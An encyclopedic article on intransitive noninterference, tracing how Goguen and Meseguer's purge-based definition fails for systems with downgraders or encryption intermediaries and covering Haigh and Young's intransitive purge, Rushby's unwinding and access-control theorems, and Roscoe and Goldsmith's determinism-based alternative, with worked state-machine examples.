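# Intransitive noninterference: policies that let one component influence another only through a trusted intermediary

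## What it means to force influence through an intermediary

Intransitive noninterference is a family of definitions in computer security for systems in which one component may affect another only through a third component that the designers trust. A may influence B and B may influence C, but A may influence C only through B, so the relation "may directly influence" is not transitive. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced the term "noninterference" in *Security Policies and Security Models* for a mathematical condition under which one user's actions have no effect on what another user sees. That condition cannot express influence through an intermediary, and researchers have since repaired it in conflicting ways.

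### Encryption, release and labelling

The standard example comes from Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992). A controller sits between a computer and a network and encrypts what goes out. Its Red side receives messages in plain text. Red sends the body of each message to an encryption device, Crypto, and sends the header through an unencrypted path, the Bypass, because the network's switches have to read it. The Black side rejoins the two and transmits the result. Information may get from Red to Black only through Crypto and the Bypass.

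Rushby (1981) had already explained the reason for this design in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*. Red's software is too large and complex to verify, so nobody can rule out that it will send user data over the Bypass disguised as headers. A small censor on the Bypass checks that the traffic looks like legitimate protocol exchange, which reduces the possible leakage to a tolerable level. How much the censor should let through is a separate problem. Red and Black have to communicate, and the requirement concerns which channels they use.

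The downgrader is the other standard case. Under this policy, information may rise directly through the four American classification levels, from Unclassified to Top Secret, but it may come down only through a trusted component, the Downgrader. Organisations need some way to move information down, and *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* mentions battle plans, freedom of information requests and encrypted messages that cross an insecure network. The 1981 paper describes the ACCAT Guard, a facility for exchanging messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages going up passed freely, while a human Security Watch Officer decided whether to release those going down. The Guard's builders put it on an operating-system kernel that permitted only upward flow, so every downward message had to travel through "trusted processes" designed to bypass the kernel's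 rule. Verifying those processes took far more resources than planned, and as Rushby complained, no formal model of the time defined what the verifiers had to prove.

W. E. Boebert and R. Y. Kain reached the same structure through work on integrity, the protection of data from tampering. Their paper appears in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, edited by Katzke and Ruthberg (1989). They call a subsystem an "assured pipeline" if data must pass through it to get from a particular source to a particular destination. Their example is a labeller, which puts the classification at the top and bottom of every page before a document goes to the printer. To show that the labeller is secure, one has to prove that no data can bypass it, that nobody can undo its work afterwards, and that it labels correctly. Only the last of these is a property of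 the labeller's own program, while the other two depend on the system around it.

Boebert and Kain tried to get those surrounding guarantees by ranking data according to integrity, and no ranking worked. If labelled and unlabelled data rank equally, the system cannot tell them apart and a hostile program can strip the labels. Ranking labelled data lower has the same defect. If labelled data rank higher, every module in the pipeline needs an exemption to move data upward. So they dropped the ranking and wrote down who may touch what:

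| | Unlabelled data | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| User programs | read, modify | no access |
| Labeller | read | read, modify |
| Output module | no access | read |

A user program can reach the printer only by leaving unlabelled data for the labeller to pick up.

Rushby's early idea for checking a structure of this kind was to cut the permitted channels and see whether any others remained. If two components communicate through a shared object X, giving the sender a private copy X1 and the receiver a separate copy X2 cuts that channel. If the components then have no connection, X must have been the only channel between them. By 1992 Rushby had reported a subtle flaw in this argument. Even a sound version would have offered only a way to verify the policy, and a way to state it would still have been missing.

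### The machine and the policy

Stating it takes a model of the system. Eggert and colleagues use a deterministic state machine with these parts:

- a set of states, one of which, s₀, is the initial state;
- a set of actions, which one can think of as commands or inputs;
- a function step, which takes a state and an action to exactly one next state;
- a set of domains, where a domain is a component, a user or a security level, and a function dom that maps each action to the domain performing it;
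- a function obs, where obs(s, u) is what domain u observes in state s.

Write s₀·α for the state that the machine reaches from s₀ after the sequence of actions α. Since step is a function, the sequence of actions fixes the final state and with it everything that anybody observes there. The domains share no clock, so only the order of actions counts. (Rushby's 1992 machine returns an output for each action and has no separate observation of states. Eggert and colleagues expect similar results for such variants.)

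A policy is a relation between domains. The notation u ↝ v means "u may directly influence v". Every policy includes u ↝ u, because nothing can stop a domain from having information about itself. The encryption controller's policy consists of Red ↝ Crypto, Red ↝ Bypass, Crypto ↝ Black and Bypass ↝ Black, plus an arrow from each domain to itself. It has no arrow from Red to Black. Arrows may also run back towards the secret side. The downgrader policy in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) has an arrow from the low domain to the downgrader, so that low users can file requests for release.

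Van der Meyden attaches two intuitions to the arrow, secrecy and influence. A missing arrow from u to v means that v learns nothing directly from u, and also that u can do nothing directly to v. The encryption controller is mainly a secrecy case, because user data must not show on the network. The concern with the labeller is influence, because a hostile program might determine what comes out of the printer. One relation can serve for both because, for Rushby, information flows from u to v exactly when u's actions make the system behave differently, as v perceives it, from how it would behave without them.

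### Purge and P-security

That suggests testing for interference by deleting u's actions from the history and checking whether v could notice. Goguen and Meseguer define noninterference for groups of users. A group G does not interfere with a group G′ if, after any sequence of commands, every user in G′ receives the same output as they would if all of G's commands were removed from the sequence. They define a security policy as a set of such assertions.

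With a policy relation in hand, one deletion per observer is enough. The purge of a sequence α for an observer u, written purge(α, u), is what remains of α after one deletes every action a for which dom(a) ↝ u does not hold. A machine is P-secure for the policy if, for every domain u and all sequences α and β,

purge(α, u) = purge(β, u) implies obs(s₀·α, u) = obs(s₀·β, u).

So u's observation depends only on the actions of domains that may directly influence u. Purging a sequence twice gives the same result as purging it once, so the condition is equivalent to the older formulation obs(s₀·α, u) = obs(s₀·purge(α, u), u).

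In a simple example, two domains, High and Low, share a printer under a policy with Low ↝ High and no arrow back. High's only action, h, prints a document for High, and Low's only action, l, prints one for Low. The printer numbers all jobs from a single counter, and Low observes the number on its own latest job. Low therefore observes 1 after l and 2 after h l. Because h belongs to High, purge(h l, Low) = l = purge(l, Low). The purges agree but the observations differ, so the machine is not P-secure. High can use this leak to send Low one bit by printing, or not printing, before an agreed job.

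If each domain has its own counter, Low's number is the number of l's in the sequence. Deleting the h's doesn't change that number, so the condition holds for Low on every sequence. The condition is trivially true for High, because both domains may influence High and so purge(α, High) is α itself.

Arguments about all sequences get hard quickly in a real system. Goguen and Meseguer (1984), in *Unwinding and Inference Control*, therefore gave an "unwinding theorem", which replaces them with a simple condition that is necessary and sufficient for multilevel security (the military system of clearances). In Rushby's version one chooses, for each domain u, an equivalence relation on states that means "these look the same to u", and then proves three unwinding conditions, here restated for observations of states:

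- If two states look the same to u, then u observes the same thing in both.
- If two states look the same to u, they still do after the same action in each.
- If a domain may not influence u, its actions leave the state looking the same to u.

P-security follows by induction on the length of the sequence. For the repaired printer, two states look the same to Low when Low's counter has the same value in both. The action h does not change that counter, and l adds one to it in either state, which completes the proof. Rushby also proved a converse, that suitable equivalence relations exist for any machine that is secure in this sense.

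Even where P-security works well, it protects High's actions but not the data already in the machine, because every comparison starts from the same s₀. A system that shows Low a secret file stored there from the start can still be P-secure. The proof also applies only to the model. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function covers everything the system shows its users, and they set aside whatever users find out by other means. This is the mediation assumption, which says that the real system has no channels beyond those in the model. If Low can hear the printer through the wall, the theorem about the counters is still true but does not rule out that leak.

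### Why the definition fails with an intermediary

In their 1982 paper, Goguen and Meseguer explicitly say that they do not assume policies are transitive, and they list downgrading and channel control among the policies they can handle. Eggert and colleagues nevertheless describe the early work as assuming transitivity. Problems appear only when one tries to apply the approach to intransitive policies.

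The policy H ↝ D ↝ L has a high domain H, a downgrader D and a low domain L, with no arrow from H to L. Eggert and colleagues give a small machine for this policy that can be described with two bits, x and y, both initially 0. H's action h sets x to 1, D's action d copies x into y, and L's action l changes nothing. H and D observe x, while L observes only y. L can therefore detect that H has acted, but only after D has released that information, which is what a downgrader is meant to ensure. A broken version of the machine is identical except that L observes x directly.

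| Sequence | Purge for L | L observes, sound machine | L observes, broken machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | l | 0 | 0 |
| h l | l | 0 | 1 |
| d l | d l | 0 | 0 |
| h d l | d l | 1 | 1 |

A good definition would classify the broken machine as insecure because of the sequence h l, in which H has acted and D has not, yet L still learns of H's action. P-security does, since l and h l have the same purge but L observes different things after them. However, it also classifies the sound machine as insecure. The sequences h d l and d l both purge to d l, because there is no arrow from H to L and the purge therefore removes h regardless of what D does afterwards. L observes 1 after one sequence and 0 after the other, which P-security forbids, so L may never learn what D legitimately released to it.

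Adding the arrow H ↝ L does not help, because the purge for L then deletes nothing and both machines pass, including the broken one. Rushby likewise concludes that, for the encryption controller, omitting the arrow from Red to Black is too strong a requirement, because Black must be able to observe Red's activity somehow, and that including it is too weak, because it permits unrestricted communication.

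Goguen and Meseguer's assertions are finer-grained, since they can mention commands as well as users, but they run into the same difficulty. In one of their diagrams, process a sends to b over a channel A1, and b sends on to c over another channel. They assert that a's commands outside A1 do not interfere with b, c or the remaining process d. This leaves a's commands inside A1 unrestricted, so a system in which such a command writes directly into c's view, skipping b, satisfies every assertion they list for the diagram. Adding an assertion that a does not interfere with c at all would rule out that system, but b could then no longer relay anything. They presented the list as partial and promised a way to produce the complete one in a later paper. Rushby judges the method incorrect and says that its inventors had recognised this by 1984 and were proposing extensions.

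Rushby could find only one satisfactory interpretation of P-security for the policy A ↝ B ↝ C with no arrow from A to C. B has to consist of two isolated halves, B1 and B2, where A affects B1 and B2 affects C. B1 must not affect B2, or A's actions would show up in C's observations. It is then more natural to list B1 and B2 as separate domains, with the arrows A ↝ B1 and B2 ↝ C. Those arrows do not connect, so the policy is trivially transitive, and writing it as an intransitive policy was misleading.

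This is an argument about what makes sense, not a theorem, and the original definition still has one use that some researchers value. Purge keeps D's own actions when L is the observer. Suppose that D is a human officer who reads the bit x on a screen and types "send 0" or "send 1" accordingly. What L observes depends only on which command the officer typed, so the machine is P-secure, but L still gets the bit. The machine isolates the two halves of D, and the officer connects them from outside. An encryption device has no officer to do this and computes its output from whatever Red sent, so P-security rules it out.

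Rushby also proved that the transitive policies, which are the ones the 1982 definition suits, are exactly the multilevel security policies. A multilevel security policy gives each domain a clearance from a partially ordered set of labels and allows u ↝ v exactly when v's clearance is at least as high as u's. Dorothy Denning had reached essentially the same result in 1976. No assignment of clearances can therefore express a policy with a compulsory intermediary, which is why Boebert and Kain could not find a ranking for their labeller.

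The table also indicates that purge ignores the order of events. In h l, nothing could have carried information from H to L, but in h d l, d could have. The repair that Rushby credits to Haigh and Young deletes h from h l and keeps it in h d l.

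## The first repair: keep every action that has a permitted route

Thomas Haigh and William Young, of Honeywell, encountered the problem in the Secure Ada Target, a design for a secure computer. Its policy combined military clearances with "type enforcement", the kind of table Boebert and Kain wrote for their labeller. Clearances already had a noninterference definition. In *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT* (1987), Haigh and Young gave a corresponding definition for the tables and called it multidomain security. Rushby adopted their definition in 1992, formalized a part they had described only in words, and replaced their method of proof.

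Under the policy A ↝ B ↝ C, the original purge deletes all of A's actions, including those whose effects B may properly have passed on to C. Haigh and Young's purge deletes an action of A only if no later action of B could have carried its effect to C. If deleting such an action still changes what C observes, the effect must have reached C by a route that the policy doesn't allow. If B has acted since A's action, a change in what C observes isn't evidence of a violation, so the test should keep A's action.

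Rushby credits Haigh and Young with seeing that one has to examine everything that happens after an action to decide whether it may influence a given observer. Knowing who performed the action is not enough, because the same command from the same user may be allowed to influence the observer in one run but not in another, or the first time it occurs in a run but not the second.

### Sources and the intransitive purge

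The formal definition keeps track of who could still influence the observer. Write ε for the empty sequence, and aα for a sequence that starts with the action a and continues with α. For an observer u, sources(α, u) is the set of domains that have a permitted route to u through the actions in α:

- sources(ε, u) = {u}.
- sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)}, if dom(a) ↝ v for some v in sources(α, u).
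- sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u) otherwise.

The intransitive purge, ipurge(α, u), keeps an action exactly when its domain is one of the sources at that point:

- ipurge(ε, u) = ε.
- ipurge(aα, u) = a followed by ipurge(α, u), if dom(a) is in sources(aα, u).
- ipurge(aα, u) = ipurge(α, u) otherwise.

These rules remove actions from the front of the sequence, so the calculation gives no answer until it reaches the end. *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) gives an equivalent version that starts at the end and is easier to do by hand. It goes through the sequence backwards while maintaining a set of domains, which at first contains only u. If an action's domain may influence some member of the set, it keeps the action and adds its domain to the set. Otherwise it deletes the action and leaves the set unchanged.

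In this example, the policy is A ↝ B ↝ C, a is an action of A, b is an action of B, and C is the observer. The table shows the sequences a b and b a built backward from their last actions.

| Sequence | sources for C | ipurge for C | purge for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | {C} | ε | ε |
| b | {B, C} | b | b |
| a b | {A, B, C} | a b | b |
| a | {C} | ε | ε |
| b a | {B, C} | b | b |

In a b, the action b adds B to the set of sources, and ipurge keeps the earlier a because A ↝ B. In b a, the set contains only C when the calculation reaches a. A may not influence C directly, and b happened too early to pass on the effect of a, so ipurge deletes a. The original purge reduces both sequences to b. In a b a, ipurge keeps the first a and deletes the last.

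*Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2013) describes the result of ipurge as the largest subsequence of actions that could form part of a permitted chain of effects ending at u. The effects need only be possible, because ipurge depends only on who acted and in what order. It keeps a in the sequence a b even if b is a command that is unaffected by anything A has done.

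### IP-security

A machine is IP-secure for a policy if, for every domain u and every sequence α,

obs(s₀·α, u) = obs(s₀·ipurge(α, u), u).

So u observes what it would have observed if the actions without a permitted route to u had never happened. Any two sequences with the same intransitive purge must also give u the same observation, because purging a purged sequence changes nothing. This covers runs in which just a few of the hidden actions are missing, or in which there are extra ones. Von Oheimb (2004), in *Information Flow Control Revisited*, points out that for deterministic machines this apparently stronger requirement is no stronger than comparing each run only with its fully purged version.

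The repaired definition correctly accepts the sound two-bit downgrader machine and rejects the broken one. In both machines, h sets x to 1 and d copies x into y. In the sound machine, L observes y, which is 1 exactly when some d has followed some h. The intransitive purge for L keeps every d and every h that has a d after it, so purging doesn't change what L observes. The broken machine, in which L observes x directly, fails because h l purges to l, but L observes 1 after h l and 0 after l.

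Rushby attaches outputs to actions instead of letting domains observe states, and van der Meyden proved that this does not affect whether a machine is IP-secure. One can translate a machine of Rushby's kind by letting each domain observe the last output it received, and the original is IP-secure exactly when the translation is.

A single action of D is enough to keep every earlier action of H. A machine in which d shows L the complete history of H's commands is therefore IP-secure, even if the downgrader's owners meant to release only one document. Supporters of the definition accept this because they want the policy to describe only the architecture. Eggert and colleagues explain that in the encryption controller, the structure ensures that everything from Red to Black goes through Crypto or the Bypass. A separate verification shows that these two components, which are simple enough to verify,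 obey their local rules, and Red and Black need no verification.

The definition also agrees with the old one for transitive policies, where the old one worked. Under such a policy, every domain in sources(α, u) may influence u directly. This holds at the start, when the only source is u. If the calculation later adds dom(a) because dom(a) ↝ v for a source v, then v ↝ u already holds, and transitivity gives dom(a) ↝ u. Conversely, u is always a source, so ipurge never deletes an action whose domain may influence u directly. Therefore, for transitive policies, ipurge and purge are the same function, and IP-security is the same condition as P-security.

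Rushby concluded from this that the transitive theory came first and became the standard by historical accident. He proposed treating the intransitive theory as basic and multilevel security as a special case. Nobody would then have to argue informally that purge makes little sense for intransitive policies, because the question of using it there would not come up.

### One change to the unwinding conditions

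Rushby's unwinding theorem for intransitive policies again uses relations on states that mean "these look the same to u". It keeps two of the three conditions for P-security, which Rushby calls output consistency (u observes the same thing in states that look the same to u) and local respect (a domain's actions leave the state looking the same to anyone it may not influence). It replaces the third, step consistency, with weak step consistency, which requires only that two states still look the same to u after an action a if they looked the same to both u and dom(a) before it. A machine that meets these three conditions is IP-secure.

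Output consistency ties the relations to what the domains observe. Without it, one could declare that all states look the same to every domain, and the other two conditions would hold for any machine. Local respect rules out a direct effect of one domain on another when the policy has no arrow from the first to the second.

Ordinary step consistency has no clause about dom(a), the domain that performs action a, so what u observes after a may depend only on what u observed before it. The weak condition also lets this depend on what dom(a) observed before the action. An intermediary can therefore pass u information that u did not have, as long as the intermediary could observe it.

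The sound downgrader machine needs this freedom. Let two states look the same to L when they agree on y, and the same to H or D when they agree on x. Take two states with y = 0, one with x = 0 and the other with x = 1. They look the same to L, but after d, y is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so ordinary step consistency fails. Including x in L's view would fix this but break local respect, because h changes x and H may not influence L. Weak step consistency does not apply to this pair, since D can tell the states apart. Two states that look the same to both L and D agree on x and y, so d gives them the same y. Local respect also holds, because h does not change y and d does not change x. The remaining checks are just as short.

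In the broken machine, L observes x, so output consistency requires x to be part of L's view. Then h changes L's view without permission, no matter which relations we choose.

Transitive policies also let domains pass information on, but they can use the stricter condition because views can be nested under such policies. One can always redefine u's view to include the views of all the domains that may influence u, and the other conditions still hold. Two states that look the same to u then also look the same to any acting domain that may influence u, so the extra clause adds nothing. Rushby used this construction to prove that the two unwinding theorems agree for transitive policies. The construction fails with an intermediary, because L's view would have to include D's, and H is allowed to change D's view but not L's.

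Von Oheimb recommends the weak condition even for transitive policies because it is easier to establish in applications. He presents this as an improvement on Rushby, although Rushby's theorem, as stated, already covers every policy in which each domain may influence itself. He did relax Rushby's requirement that the relations be equivalences, provided that every domain's relation relates the initial state to itself and that local respect is stated slightly differently.

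### The induction

The proof has to track the views of other domains as well as u's. For example, if L is the observer and the sequence is h d, we can only show that d has the same effect on what L sees in two runs if the runs looked the same to D just before d. The proof therefore has to track D's view during h. At each point, the set of sources contains exactly the domains whose views matter. Rushby therefore proves by induction on the length of α that if the states s and t look the same to every domain in sources(α, u), then s·α and t·ipurge(α, u) look the same to u.

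The claim holds for the empty sequence because u is its own source. Now assume the claim for α and consider aα, starting from states s and t that look the same to every domain in sources(aα, u).

If ipurge keeps a, both runs perform it. Let v be any domain in sources(α, u). The states s and t look the same to v and to dom(a), which is a source because ipurge kept a. If dom(a) ↝ v, the next states look the same to v by weak step consistency. Otherwise, by local respect, a does not change v's view in either run.

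If ipurge deletes a, only the run from s performs it. The deletion also means that the policy forbids dom(a) from influencing any domain in sources(α, u), since otherwise dom(a) would be a source too. By local respect, the state then looks the same to all of those domains before and after a.

In both cases the runs reach states that look the same to every domain in sources(α, u), and the assumption about α covers the rest of the sequence. Setting s = t = s₀ and applying output consistency then yields IP-security. Rushby proved only that the conditions are sufficient. According to *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016), van der Meyden later showed that they exactly characterize a stricter definition.

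The claim covers more than the theorem needs, because s and t can be different states. Von Oheimb noticed that it therefore also protects secrets that were in the machine from the start, which the older definitions do not. He made the claim a separate security property called noninfluence. If two initial states differ only in a file that H alone can see, they look the same to D and L, so L cannot tell them apart after any sequence in which no action of H comes before an action of D. The proof requires no conditions beyond those for IP-security.

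Von Oheimb used a simpler property related to noninfluence, with two domains and no intermediary, to analyse the Infineon SLE66, a smart card processor. The proof revealed that the chip could leak one encrypted secret or the encryption key itself. The chip's designers had explicitly allowed this because they had no practical way to prevent it, and the chip locks completely straight afterwards, so a spy cannot get both.

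### Haigh and Young's own theorem

Haigh and Young also published an unwinding theorem, which Rushby argues is incorrect. Their version keeps output consistency and ordinary step consistency but changes local respect. It requires an action a to leave the state looking the same to u whenever a is "purgeable" with respect to u. But whether an action is purgeable depends on the actions that follow it, and the condition specifies no sequence of actions. Haigh and Young defined the term informally and only sketched the proof, so Rushby could not work out what they meant.

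He tried the possible readings of the new condition. If it is stricter than local respect, the theorem covers fewer machines than the ordinary theorem, which already excludes intermediaries. If it is more lenient, it sometimes lets an action change u's view without permission, and it is hard to see how the two unchanged conditions could limit that change.

His example has four domains, U, V, W and X. U and V may influence W, and W may influence X, but U and V may not influence X directly. The machine has three registers, u, v and x, all initially 0, and each domain has one action:

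- U sets u to 1.
- V sets v to 2.
- W sets x to u + v.
- X outputs x.

X learns about U and V only when W acts, as the policy requires. An insecure variant differs only in that X outputs u + v directly. X can then tell at any time which of U and V have acted, because the four combinations give the outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Rushby's conditions distinguish the two machines. Suppose U sees the register u, V sees v, X sees x, and W sees both u and v. When W acts, the new value of x depends only on what W sees, so weak step consistency holds. In the insecure variant, X's output depends on u + v. X's view must therefore include u + v, so U's action violates local respect.

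Under ordinary step consistency, W's action is a problem even in the secure machine, because it changes x in a way that nothing in X's view explains. The obvious remedy is to add u and v to X's view, but then U's action changes that view. If Haigh and Young's condition does not allow this change, their theorem does not cover a very simple secure machine. If the condition does allow it, the insecure variant also meets all three conditions, since its registers change in the same way, and the theorem is false. Rushby is more guarded in his conclusion than in his abstract, and considers it likely that the theorem is either false or true for only a very small class of systems and policies. This is probably as far as the argument can go, because a theorem that relies on an undefined term cannot have a strict counterexample. None of this affects Haigh and Young's definition of security, which Rushby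 accepts.

Because earlier attempts had gone wrong, Rushby wrote out his theorem in Ehdm, a specification and verification system from SRI, where he worked, and used its theorem prover to check the proof. The proof rests on fifteen definitions and six axioms. Five of the axioms describe lists and the sixth is a general principle of induction. Rushby built a model to show that the list axioms do not contradict one another. He remarks that simple type-checking would have exposed a mismatch like the one over "purgeable". When he learned that Haigh and Young's machine lets a domain inspect the state directly, he changed the definitions and reran all the proofs, and only one needed a slight adjustment. Von Oheimb later proved his own version of the theorem in Isabelle/HOL. Proving unwinding conditions is still the standard technique for intransitive noninterference, according to *Generalized Security-Preserving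 Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025).

### Checking an access table

To apply the unwinding theorem, an engineer must find suitable relations and check every action against them. For systems that control access to storage, Rushby showed that a table of permissions can eliminate most of this work. Suppose the state consists of named locations, each holding a value. For each domain u, the set observe(u) contains the locations u may read, and alter(u) contains those u may change. Two states look the same to u if every location in observe(u) has the same value in both.

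A table by itself guarantees nothing, so something has to enforce it. Security engineers call the enforcing mechanism a reference monitor. Rushby states what it must achieve in three "reference monitor assumptions", here adapted to observations of states:

- If two states look the same to u, then u observes the same thing in both.
- Suppose that two states look the same to dom(a), and that a changes location n in at least one of them. Then n has the same value in both states after a.
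- If a changes location n, then n is in alter(dom(a)).

The middle assumption means that a domain can compute new values only from what it may read. Its wording is roundabout because a location that dom(a) cannot read may hold different values in the two states before a runs. If a doesn't change that location, the values still differ afterwards, which is allowed.

The access-control theorem adds one condition on the table: if some location is in both alter(u) and observe(v), then u ↝ v. Any machine that satisfies this and the three assumptions is IP-secure. The proof shows that the unwinding conditions hold. Output consistency is the first assumption. For weak step consistency, consider a location that v can read. If action a changes it in either state, the assumption about new values makes the results equal. Otherwise, its values were already equal. For local respect, if a changes something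 in v's view, then dom(a) has permission to alter a location that v may observe, so the condition on the table gives dom(a) ↝ v.

Boebert and Kain's table for the labeller passes the check. User programs can alter unlabelled data, which the labeller reads, so the policy must include an arrow from user programs to the labeller. The labeller can alter labelled data, which the output module reads, so the policy must also include an arrow from the labeller to the output module. The labeller cannot alter unlabelled data and the output module cannot alter anything, so the policy needs no arrows in the reverse direction. User programs cannot alter any location that the output module can read, so the policy can omit an arrow from user programs to the output module. The check compares sets of locations for each pair of domains, without considering sequences of actions, and establishes that user data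 can reach the printer only through the labeller.

Rushby had proved a similar theorem for transitive policies, with the additional condition that if u ↝ v, then v can read everything u can. For the labeller, this condition would require the output module to be able to read unlabelled data, which user programs can write, and that would open the forbidden direct channel. The intransitive theorem does not need this condition because it requires only weak step consistency.

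The assumption about new values is stricter than necessary. Suppose a program may append to a log but not read it. The log's new contents depend on its old contents, which the program cannot see, so the machine violates the assumption even if everyone who reads the log is allowed to learn what the program does. Von Oheimb's version requires equal results only when the two states also look the same to the domain that reads the location and the policy lets the writer influence that domain. This version allows the log, and the theorem still holds.

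Engineers use tables of this kind in separation kernels, small operating-system kernels that divide one machine into isolated partitions. Zhao (2015), in *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels*, describes a matrix of permitted flows between partitions, which the kernel reads as configuration data at startup. The enforcing mechanism should be impossible to bypass, active on every access, safe from tampering, and small enough to verify. Zhao notes that these ideas are intuitive but hard to formalise and prove directly. Rushby's assumptions capture part of them. An action that bypassed the mechanism to write would change a location outside its domain's alter set, and one that bypassed it to read could make a new value depend on something the domain may not observe.

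This check works only if the list of locations is complete. The shared printer with a single job counter fails the check if the counter is listed, because High alters it and Low observes it. If the designers leave the counter off because they consider it internal to the printer, the table passes and the leak remains. The Bell and La Padula model, the most influential early access-control model, had a similar problem when it was applied to the Multics operating system. Two of the operations for changing access rights allowed insecure flows because the model did not treat the access table itself as an object that users could read or alter. Rushby's theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that the table never changes. For systems where the table can change, he recommends directly verifying each operation that changes it against the unwinding conditions.

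## The second view: the intermediary's own actions must explain what gets through

Rushby's theorems give engineers ways to prove IP-security, but A. W. Roscoe and M. H. Goldsmith argued in *What is intransitive noninterference?* (1999) that the property itself is too weak for a system with a downgrader. According to Mullins in *Nondeterministic Admissible Interference* (2000), they objected that after a downgrading action, low-level users may see the effects of "too many" high-level actions.

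Under the policy H ↝ D ↝ L, one action of D keeps every earlier action of H in the purged sequence. The condition for L therefore holds exactly when L's observations depend only on the complete history up to D's last action and on L's own actions since then. Any fact about that history may reach L's view by any path. *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) restates the objection that any action by the downgrader "opens the floodgates".

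### Three faulty systems that pass

Roscoe and Goldsmith's first example is a file system in which downgrading one file also releases another. In a minimal version, H has two files, f and g, and each holds 0 until H writes 1 to it. D has a single action, which should copy only f to a place where L can read it but, because of a bug, also copies g. If D acts alone, L sees 0 for g. If H writes 1 to g before D acts, L sees 1. The intransitive purge doesn't delete H's write, because it comes before D's action. The two runs therefore still differ after purging, so IP-security does not require L to see the same value in both.

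In the second example, downgrading a file restores an older, secret version of it. Suppose H writes a draft containing a secret bit and replaces it with a clean text, and D then downgrades the file. L should get the clean text but gets the draft, and so learns the bit. Both of H's writes come before D's action, so the purge keeps both. Runs whose drafts contain different bits therefore have different purges, and the definition allows L to tell them apart.

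The third example is a network with a guard and a hidden bypass. The guard inspects packets on their way from H to L, while the bypass holds a copy of each packet until the guard next acts and then delivers it to L. L receives the packet even if the guard's action was to reject it, yet the machine satisfies IP-security because the guard acted after H sent the packet. IP-security would catch a bypass that delivered packets immediately, since L would then learn of them in runs where the guard had not yet acted. It misses only a leak that waits for the guard. The main purpose of the policy, however, is to make H's data reach L through the guard, and the definition requires only that the guard act in between.

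Rushby's unwinding conditions also fail to expose these faults. One can define D's view to include everything H has ever written, including old versions and the packets in the bypass, and L's view to include only what the system has delivered. H's actions then never change L's view, and the effect of D's actions on L's view depends only on what D's view contains. All the conditions hold, so a computer-checked proof would certify all three systems. This holds even though the guard cannot read the packets in the bypass, because the theorem allows a domain's view to contain more than the domain observes.

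### Separate domains for each file

A finer policy catches the first bug by replacing H and D with separate domains for each file, with the arrows H_f ↝ D_f ↝ L and H_g ↝ D_g ↝ L. Releasing f is now an action of D_f, which H_g may not influence. If H_g writes to g and then D_f acts, the purge for L deletes the write. In the unpurged run, the write still changes L's view of g, so the machine violates the policy.

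This works well only while the files are independent. If the system lets H copy g into f, the policy needs an arrow from H_g to H_f. Suppose H writes to g, then writes unrelated data to f, and D_f releases f. The purge keeps the write to f because D_f acts later, and it keeps the write to g because H_g may influence H_f. A bug that releases f along with whatever g contained when H last wrote to f would again pass.

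Giving each file its own domain does not help with the second example, because the old and new versions belong to the same file. Each version would need its own domain, and since every action belongs to one fixed domain, the name of each write would have to include a version number. In the network, which has no files, each sender could instead have its own domain and a matching part of the guard, but this would catch only a bypass that releases one sender's packets when the guard handles another's.

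### Hiding H and testing for determinism

Roscoe and Goldsmith define their alternative in CSP, a mathematical notation for interacting processes, and do not use the intransitive purge. A CSP process can take part in events or refuse them. CSP has no separate concept of observation, so L reading a 1 and L typing a command are both events. Each event belongs to one domain.

The test for L concerns the events of every domain that may not directly influence L, which here means H's events. It runs the system together with a process called Chaos, which may perform or refuse any of these events at any moment, and hides the events from view. The result is the system as it appears to someone who can see D and L but does not know what H is doing. The system is secure for L if this resulting process is deterministic in L's events. This means that, for any visible history σ and any event c of L, the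 process must not be able both to continue σ with c and to come to rest after σ in a state where it refuses c.

Because H's choices are now hidden, any effect they had on L would make L look unpredictable. The test for L does not require D's events to be predictable, because H may influence D in ways that cannot be predicted without seeing H. The same test then applies to every other domain.

Roscoe and Goldsmith proved that the condition has a simpler form when the system itself is deterministic. If two histories have the same purge for a domain u, in the simple sense of 1982, then any event of u that can immediately follow one history must also be able to immediately follow the other.

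Van der Meyden confirmed the connection by translating state machines into CSP. In his first translation, each action becomes an event. In every state, each domain can also perform an event that reports its current observation and leaves the state unchanged. The resulting process meets Roscoe and Goldsmith's condition exactly when the machine is P-secure. For these machines, their proposal therefore applies the original definition, P-security, to intransitive policies. Most researchers consider this inappropriate, and van der Meyden cites Roscoe and Goldsmith as the exception.

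Even without an intermediary, requiring determinism rules out a system that gives L a random number, although the number has nothing to do with H. Roscoe proposed low-determinism in 1995 for ordinary policies with a high and a low side. Its advantage over many other security properties is that it still holds when developers refine a design by removing some of its possible behaviours.

### The downgrader has to name what it releases

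All three faulty systems fail the new test, but so does a correct downgrader such as the sound two-bit machine, in which d copies H's bit x to where L can read it. When H's actions are hidden, the histories h d and d look the same, but L observes different things after each. This problem led Haigh and Young to replace the simple purge.

Roscoe and Goldsmith change the model of the downgrader and keep the definition. In the two-bit machine, two events, "release 0" and "release 1", replace d, and the system refuses the one that does not match x. With H hidden, the two histories are now "release 1" and "release 0", so they differ, and each determines what L observes. In a file system, there is a separate event "release file f with contents c" for every possible c. D's events then form a log of what D has let through, and everything L sees must follow from this log and L's own events.

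The three faults still cause a failure when the downgrader keeps such a log. If releasing f also releases g, L's view varies with g, but the log contains only the contents of f. If the system delivers an old draft, L's view varies with the secret in the draft, but the log contains the clean text. In the network, if the guard's events are "pass packet m" and "reject" and the bypass delivers a rejected packet, L's view varies with the packet, but the log contains "reject" in every case.

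| System | IP-security | IP-security with separate domains for each file | Roscoe and Goldsmith, contents named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct file downgrader | passes | passes | passes |
| Release of f also releases g | passes | fails | fails |
| Release restores an old version | passes | passes | fails |
| Bypass that waits for the guard | passes | no files to separate | fails |

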